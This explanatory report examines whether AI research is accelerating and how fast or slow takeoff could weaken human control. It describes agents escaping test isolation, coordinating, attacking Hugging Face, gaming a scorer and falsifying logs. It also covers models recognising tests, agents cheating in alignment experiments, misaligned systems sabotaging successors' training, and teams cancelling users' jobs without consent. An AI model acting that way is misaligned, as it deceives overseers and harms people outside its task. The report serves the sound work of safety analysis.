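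3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

The result is close to the staff's own figure of twelve, but both numbers are uncertain. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey on AI use was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Cotra's result depends heavily on the weights assumed for compute and labour. If compute contributes two-thirds and labour one-third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the square in the second step becomes a cube and the range becomes eight to 27.

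| Quantity | Recent estimate for Anthropic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | More code isn't always more useful work |
| Researcher productivity | More than 2 (Kwa), about 10 (Cotra), about 12 (staff) | Rests on models or self-reports |
| Overall progress | About 2 times the earlier rate | Rests on benchmarks and confidential data |

### From METR's figures to a forecast for 2027

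The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group estimates that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's two numbers imply about the same figure if the causes of a speed-up multiply. AI's 80% of a doubling is then 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. By the group's reckoning, this speed-up has come five months earlier than in the scenario.

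The group then forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Its methods give these dates:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
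| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability-index point on research productivity | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

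All the authors think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. The February date is especially uncertain. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Keeping only the matching runs therefore means relying on the model's most extreme cases. That is reasonable if the model's structure was right and its settings were wrong, but the group's analysis of what went wrong reached no firm conclusion.

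The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. When the group graded *AI 2027* against the events of 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. A year later, one report brought the dates forward again. The two assessments of the scenario can both be right, since the first covers general progress in 2025 and the second covers AI's contribution to research in late 2026. But forecasts that move by years in response to one new measurement can't be accurate to the month.

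Paul Christiano was for years the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, but in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path, if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers skip precautions that would slow them down. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

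This still leaves the odds at two to one against superintelligence within the year, so it isn't a prediction of a fast takeoff. But if superintelligence did arrive by late 2027 and soon doubled world output in a single year, it would do so before any four-year doubling had been completed, which would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's economic test.

### Reasons to doubt an explosion

Progress can double in speed and then stay at the new speed. Davidson distinguishes this from continued acceleration in *Updates from METR report* (2026), which treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. For progress to keep accelerating with compute fixed, better models must add a lot of research labour, that labour must produce more research despite limited compute, and the research must produce better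 models.

Davidson finds that the link from better models to labour is much stronger than expected. The link from labour to research also looks somewhat stronger, because a doubling of progress without faster compute growth rules out the most severe bottlenecks some economists have proposed. A shortage of compute could still slow progress later, and some of the best algorithmic ideas may only work at larger scales. Davidson concludes that it "could go either way".

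In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and author Ramez Naam is more sceptical. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing practical gains, and that companies need exponentially growing resources to maintain the current pace. On this view, better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing down.

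Naam's September essay argued, among other things, that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's report undercuts that argument but not the rest of the case, and Cotra's arithmetic gives the rest some support. If it took about ten times as much labour to double the pace, another doubling would take several times as much again, and more as the easy ideas run out. However, the size of Naam's gap is open to dispute. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that the loop is less than a factor of two short of sustaining itself.

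Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

Some of the current evidence fits their account. Even at Anthropic, staff can't keep up with what their agents write. The gains have also been measured on narrower tasks than most real work involves, since METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks and its time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. These limits might not stop an explosion confined to AI research, where many results are easy to measure, but they would matter much more for how quickly it changed anything outside the AI companies.

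Many people who use AI at work don't see explosive progress. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who makes this complaint. Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but agrees that today's models are less useful because they lack basic learning abilities. Customers may also see less progress than AI companies do, partly because the companies have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power to run them.

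Even people who accept most of METR's findings disagree about how far AI will get in 2027. Small differences in how quickly an exponential accelerates lead to large differences in dates. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a superhuman AI researcher less than a 50% chance of arriving that year, "but not so far under". Barring a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

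Forecasts differ more over longer periods. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### What to watch over the next year

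The most informative measurement would be another estimate of Anthropic's pace using METR's method. If models were improving at three or four times the old rate by late 2027, without faster growth in compute, the loop would look strong enough to drive a fast takeoff. If the pace stayed near double the old rate while AI took over most of the research, the likely reason would be limited compute or ideas getting harder to find, and a slow takeoff would look more probable. Because the error bars are wide, it would take several new models to tell these cases apart.

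If the figure for all developers rose from 1.4 towards 2, the acceleration would be less likely to be caused by something specific to Anthropic's models or benchmarks.

AI's share of research work is a less reliable sign. If it kept rising at the same linear rate as from March (1%) to August (26%), it would reach 100% around November 2027, but the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. Progress on research problems without a clear score would be a stronger sign than further gains in coding. So would shorter gaps between model generations, since Ord's analysis shows that the length of each round matters a lot.

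If no superhuman AI researcher exists by mid-2027, the February estimate will look wrong, though several of the simpler extrapolations could still be right. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's forecast proves right, a slower takeoff will look more likely, especially if AI also begins to raise economic growth before it can do research without people.

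A deliberate slowdown would complicate all of these comparisons. Anthropic says it would expect its own measurements to shift if companies coordinated to limit the pace of development. Slow progress in 2027 would then be weak evidence of how fast a takeoff could be, unless evaluators also knew how much computing power and research effort the companies were holding back.

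## How would a fast takeoff weaken human control?

People keep control of a technology by noticing problems, working out what causes them and changing course. This takes time, and a fast takeoff would leave less of it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) uses the analogy of stopping a car, where even perfect brakes are no use if the driver has no time to react.

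The weakest step in this argument is the last one, from people having little influence over events to those events turning out badly. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to civilisation's survival, and that the same reasoning would support worrying about many other technologies. Speed is much more dangerous when something is already pushing events in a bad direction, such as misaligned AI, a race between rivals or people trying to seize power, because it takes away the time others would normally have to push back.

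### The gap between capability and control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the worry as a difference between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the AI abilities that could have serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt AI systems. The gap G widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control, whether capability rises smoothly or in a jump.

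A widening gap between capability and control doesn't prove that a catastrophe is coming. If both could be measured on a common scale, and capability rose from 10 to 20 while control rose from 30 to 35, G would rise from −20 to −15. Capability would be catching up, but control would still be well ahead. On the other hand, a gap that never changed could have been dangerous from the start. No common scale exists, and Sienicki and Sienicki treat the formula as shorthand unless someone defines both quantities for a particular assessment. The danger also depends heavily on what people allow AI systems to do, since a brilliant system with no access to anything important may be safer than a mediocre one that runs a power grid.

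The formula also doesn't explain why control would grow more slowly than capability. For that, the case against speed relies on several separate mechanisms.

### Less time for repairs and bigger steps between models

The simplest way a fast takeoff could weaken human control is by leaving developers too little time to fix faults. Suppose they discover that a model deceives its users, and each attempt to fix this takes six months. If a model that could do irreparable damage with the same fault is three years away, they have time for six attempts. If progress speeds up tenfold, that model arrives in under four months, before they have finished the first attempt. Fast progress could cause this even without a sudden jump. But the example assumes that AI doesn't also speed up the repairs.

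A fast takeoff also makes testing harder, because tests of one model are weaker evidence about the next when the two differ more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading plan for making very advanced AI safe, in which each generation of AI agents helps people establish that the next is safe. The plan depends on each generation being similar enough to the last that the older agents and the people working with them can still check that it is safe.

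A discontinuous jump would most obviously break this plan, but rapid continuous progress could break it too. If training a leading model still took three months while progress was ten times faster, each model would be two and a half years of ordinary progress ahead of the last. A company could keep the steps small by testing intermediate versions and waiting for the results, but this would slow it down.

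Tests are already becoming harder to trust. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour during them. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

### How people drop out of the research loop

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research from people to AI agents. Companies can hand off the work itself, the review of that work and the decisions about what to do next. The handoff of the work is furthest along. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its software.

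Human review of AI agents' activity is changing quickly too. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people therefore read at most about one in a million of all the records. That could be enough if the monitors reliably picked out the worst cases. But monitors can have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, and no company has published a test of how well its human reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

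As AI agents get faster, the remaining human steps account for more of the delay, which encourages companies to hand those steps over to AI too. Claude sessions at Anthropic already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The faster the agents get, the more a company loses by making them wait, especially if a rival doesn't.

Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. In a takeoff lasting months, researchers' knowledge would be more likely to go out of date than to be forgotten, as agents adopted new methods faster than people could learn them. Losing skills would take years, so it is more of a concern in a slow takeoff.

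Pistillo and colleagues stress that the risks of handoff could begin to appear with today's systems and don't depend on an intelligence explosion. A faster takeoff makes these risks worse by increasing the disadvantages of keeping people involved.

### How a misaligned system could shape its successors

An AI system that helps to build its successor can pass on its faults. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones. A system might tamper with the successor's training data, or with the scoring that determines which behaviour training reinforces. It might also sabotage safety tests so that developers wrongly believe the successor is safe and deploy it. The successor would be more capable and could do the same to the model after it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

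Nobody has observed a complete cycle in which a misaligned system passes its faults to its successor by influencing training, and several things would have to go wrong for one to happen. The system would need enough access to influence training, people and monitors would have to miss what it was doing, and the fault would have to survive in the next model. The last condition would be hard to meet through deliberate sabotage, because the system would face its own version of the alignment problem in making a more capable model adopt its aims. Faults could be passed on more easily by accident. If a flawed model grades the answers its successor learns from, the successor may pick up the same flaws.

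Anthropic has described a gradual version of this danger. According to Tom's Hardware, the company warned that misalignment, which is still rare in its models, could become more common and less well understood.

The cycle can happen at any speed, but in a fast takeoff, more generations of models are built between thorough human inspections. If a company audits its whole training process once a year, a hidden fault could spread to one new model between audits if each model takes a year to build, or to twelve if each takes a month.

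### Warning shots that come too late

In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed in 2021 that warning shots are less useful if highly capable, strategically aware AI arrives soon after the first significant ones. Researchers and governments would have little time to understand the evidence and act on it. Here too, rapid progress is enough to weaken human control, unless institutions speed up too.

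Having no warning shot at all would require either a discontinuity, in which AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in one step, or misaligned systems that hide their aims until nobody can stop them. Such concealment could happen in a continuous takeoff, but the systems would have to plan ahead and avoid giving themselves away. A fast takeoff makes successful concealment more likely because a clumsier system has less time to make a revealing mistake.

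It is also possible for people to see a warning and not understand it, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It intended the AI agents taking the test to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into its systems and obtained some private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

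OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. Their written reasoning showed that they mistakenly worried the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They spent most of their later effort making the cheating look legitimate, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI later explained that its version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

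OpenAI didn't understand what was happening at first. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledges that one of its teams had seen an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system and the tests resumed, but the people leading that response didn't know the message board's significance.

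Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and a day later it found they were responsible.

About eight weeks passed between the first sign and that alert. If AI progress ran at ten times its old pace, eight weeks would cover about a year and a half of ordinary progress. The incident didn't happen during such a takeoff, but it shows how long people can take to connect the signs.

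The incident is strong evidence that current AI agents can get around technical restrictions, coordinate in large numbers and cause harm that nobody ordered. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

It is much weaker evidence that AI systems are trying to take power. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They tried to falsify records of their own actions, but mainly to fool the scorer, and the false entries that investigators found were easy to spot. Some agents refused to take part because the activity was unethical. The agents also didn't corrupt the training of a successor. However, OpenAI thinks earlier training had reinforced similar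 kinds of cheating and may have made the behaviour more likely.

Better precautions might have prevented the attack. OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

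The independent investigation also has limits. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and almost all of their data came from 7 to 13 July. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the claims in its report.

In response to the warning, OpenAI paused some training, put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and introduced stricter monitoring. So a warning shot can work, at least when the harm is limited, someone outside the company notices it and there is still time to stop. In a faster takeoff, the models running in July might have been capable enough to prevent the investigation.

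### Can AI speed up safety research too?

The main reply to the argument from speed is that faster AI progress also means faster safety research. In the formula, AI would raise both C_control and C_AI. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope recursive self-improvement will lead to a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear the process.

The first substantial test was an Anthropic experiment in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find a way for a weak model to train a strong one without holding it back. This resembles the problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The weak model had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong one about 4 billion. The agents had to get the strong model to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, using the weak model's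 unreliable judgements instead of correct labels.

Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

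This is impressive, but it doesn't show that AI is four times as good as people at safety research. The researchers were tuning older methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and could submit as many attempts as they liked to the scoring system. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, some used the scoring system to work out correct answers, and others kept whichever random variation scored best.

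The results were also less impressive outside the original task. The best method worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they implemented it poorly, but an idea that works on small models may not carry over to large ones.

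A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more kinds of misbehaviour. Agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. They improved the models on all ten, and the gains carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods beat the best human proposals on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas, after about six hours of work on average.

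The humans in this comparison were 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't consider the comparison direct. They also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs, but don't know how much cheating their monitors missed.

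In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid the ten faults. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's alignment scores. This shows how useful automated safety research could be, but such research also lets one AI system influence another's values, which is the access a misalignment cycle would require.

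### Safety work that still needs judgement or time

In both experiments, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success. Wen and colleagues expect this work to become the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents take over proposing and testing ideas. If it does, the speed of safety research will depend on how many important safety problems people can turn into reliable tests.

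Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, are still easy to supervise. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because training AI on human feedback then teaches it to be convincing instead of correct. This could falsely reassure people even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research.

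One such task is judging whether a safe-looking test result would still hold for a more capable model in the real world. Researchers can't settle this by giving a possibly dangerous system real power and seeing what happens. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here the first clear evidence of a mistake might be a disaster.

Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing that a model is deceptive. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption and would fail if it were false, a 5% chance that it is false means at least a 5% chance that they all miss the deception. A thousand more studies based on that assumption wouldn't bring the chance below 5%. Using similar AI models to produce large amounts of research could make this problem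 worse, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

Human researchers make such errors too, so automation has to be compared with imperfect human work. Bowkis and colleagues think AI's errors will be harder to find, partly because they may look unlike human mistakes and partly because training removes the errors that reviewers know how to catch. Their argument has not yet been confirmed by measurement. Possible solutions include breaking hard judgements into smaller ones that people can check, but nobody has shown that these work for an overall safety assessment.

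| Safety task | How far AI could speed it up | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments on known faults | A lot | Computing power and training time |
| Reducing faults that have good tests | A lot, on the evidence so far | Whether the tests capture the real problem |
| Monitoring AI agents | A lot for detection, less for response | Missed cases and human reaction time |
| Judging whether results apply to a more capable model | Uncertain | No safe way to check the answer directly |
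| Deciding whether to deploy a model | Quickly in principle, at the cost of human control | Independent human judgement |
| Changing laws and institutions | Only partly | Negotiation, legislation and public consent |

Even when monitoring catches a problem quickly, stopping it can take much longer. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At Anthropic's reported rate of about 50 reviews a week, 5,000 alerts would take nearly two years to review, although staff would presumably work much faster in an emergency. Automatic shutdown could remove some of the delay, but companies would then rely on AI to supervise AI.

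The slow parts of safety research limit how much AI can speed it up, just as they do in capability research. Suppose a fifth of the work of establishing that a model is safe depends on human judgement that AI can't accelerate. Even if the rest became instant, the whole process could go at most five times faster. If only a twentieth of capability research were limited in this way, it could go up to twenty times faster. Safety research would then fall behind capability research, despite being much faster than it is today, unless companies waited for its results before building the next model.

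People still decide whether to start the largest training runs and deploy new models. Pistillo and colleagues think companies may soon begin handing some of these decisions to AI, and note that Anthropic is considering which ones should require human approval but hasn't yet named them. Keeping a person formally in charge may not preserve human control. In one recent trial they cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting.

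## Could control be lost in a slow takeoff?

A slow takeoff gives people more time to find and fix faults in AI systems, but it also gives companies and governments more time to become dependent on those systems. Even without a sudden jump in capability, people could lose control over the course of several years by handing AI systems so much work that they could no longer take it back.

People can hand work to AI without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to make decisions, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A slow takeoff becomes dangerous if these safeguards disappear before people notice that they need them.

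### Christiano's two stories

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff but still thought it could end badly. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control as AI spreads through the economy. Both assume that researchers have failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want.

In the story Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning causes trouble because it works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train AI to persuade a voter to support a candidate than to help the voter work out whether the candidate deserves support, because only persuasion gives quick feedback. Companies and governments would therefore give AI targets such as profit, reported crime or public satisfaction, which stand in for what they really want. As AI got better at hitting these targets, the targets would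 stop matching the real aims. Police systems might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies might make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

At first, people would notice and choose better targets. But once the economy grew too complex for them to understand, they would need AI to fix the targets, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for a while. Any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

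The other story, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that wanted influence would have good reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that they would emerge by default. Testing might not remove them, because a test for trustworthy behaviour also rewards systems that fake it. One reason for hope is that training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they were sophisticated enough to pretend.

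Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as good behaviour brought them influence. The danger comes when society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might make a few systems go wrong. Their failures would put other systems in unfamiliar conditions, making them fail too. People would be left with powerful systems they couldn't get rid of. People could also lose control without any visible destruction, for example if military leaders found that their automated forces ignored an order.

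Christiano also explains why warning shots might not come. If companies are good at fixing small failures, the first failure serious enough to justify expensive precautions may be unrecoverable.

These stories describe what failure would look like and don't predict that it will happen. In the discussion beneath *What failure looks like*, Christiano's median outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano also thought the "whimper" might be brief, with a takeover by force perhaps a year after things went badly wrong.

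Recent events fit the "whimper" better than the "bang". The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, pursued a test score at the expense of what people wanted. Nobody has caught an AI system behaving well for years in order to gain power later, though a system that was good at this would be hard to catch.

### How people could stop being needed

People might lose power even if no AI system sought it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these systems will no longer depend on people, and votes, strikes and purchases will lose much of their force too.

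In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. But a firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that used AI to decide faster, so competition would push firms to replace people even if no manager liked the overall result. As wages shrank relative to the rest of the economy, production would increasingly serve whoever controlled the money, whether people or AI systems.

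Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and they may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Rentier governments need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI could have a stronger effect than oil because it could also do the work of officials and police.

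The argument about culture is similar. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, and a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI could create and spread ideas without relying on people, so beliefs that harm people could persist.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep each other in check. For instance, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would instead depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to push politics and culture towards more automation.

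Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than ever but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

The argument shows that institutions would lose an important reason to serve people, but not that they would stop. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one while earning a great deal from it. That is some reassurance for countries that are already democratic. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and run the state. Every country so far has needed its people for at least some of these things, so we have no precedent for how a country would treat people it didn't need for any of them.

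### Small steps, complacency and dependence

In a fast takeoff, a single project might be about to cross an obvious line, and people have taken dangers of that kind seriously. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and CERN later studied whether its particle collider could cause a catastrophe. In a slow takeoff, each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so no single step may seem to justify a similar review. But small risks add up, and if each of 50 steps carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. On the other hand, small steps make each new model easier to test.

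Years of using AI without a disaster can also make people complacent, as warnings come to look more alarmist. That record is good evidence that existing systems are safe in their present uses, but much weaker evidence that the first system capable of causing a disaster will be safe. People also stop checking machines that are usually right. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answers by hand, so a calculator that was occasionally and subtly wrong could mislead its users for a long time.

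By the time people wanted to reduce their reliance on AI, doing so might be too difficult. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that AI can make a company appear to have replaced its skilled workers while it still depends on them, and that their skills are slow to rebuild. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people also rely more on AI to monitor itself as they get worse at checking its work. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other workforce, and the AI workers could stop them from going back.

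Some historical cases support this argument. Many countries banned the insecticide DDT only after it had visibly devastated bird populations. Most countries have given up chemical weapons, which are of little use against a prepared army. People gave up passenger airships after the Hindenburg disaster, but aeroplanes were already replacing them. South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their nuclear weapons, but the major nuclear powers have never cut their arsenals far enough to lose their deterrent. These cases suggest that people give up a technology when its harm is obvious or its benefits are small. Advanced AI might have enormous benefits and cause no obvious harm until it was too late.

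But the list is short, and other cases are more encouraging. Refrigerators and aerosols around the world relied on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, but governments were able to phase them out because manufacturers could switch to substitutes. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily restricted experiments on recombinant DNA until they understood the risks, although their field was small and under much less commercial pressure than AI. Retreat also doesn't have to mean giving up AI altogether, just as drug recalls, which are common, don't require anyone to give up medicine. Withdrawing one dangerous model would be manageable if its users could go back to an older one, but that wouldn't help if all the models had the same fault.

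The atomic and CERN reviews are weak evidence in either direction. In both cases the calculations were reassuring, so we don't know whether the projects would have stopped if the results had been unclear.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

If AI did most of the work in an economy, AI systems would deal with each other constantly, so it matters whether systems that behave well alone also behave well together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks and found that teams could get more done than single agents while behaving less ethically.

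In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, they asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

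With some models, teams sacrificed far more safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by a team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of a model alone, or in a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on a different task.

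The main explanation for the sepsis results was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. This brought most teams close to the level of a single agent.

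The agents in that study all worked towards the same goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They ran 77 scenarios using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and compared each team with a single coordinator that served everyone. The teams usually did worse, even when their members could send each other messages. Claude Opus 5 got these scores:

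| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of released work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

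Agents in larger teams were often passive. With the computing budget, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, while Opus 5 agents never did. Different remedies worked in different settings. Appointing a team lead helped with the computing budget, and better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score in the clinic to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. For group orders and bookings, making agents read their messages before checking out helped, but letting only one agent check out barely did.

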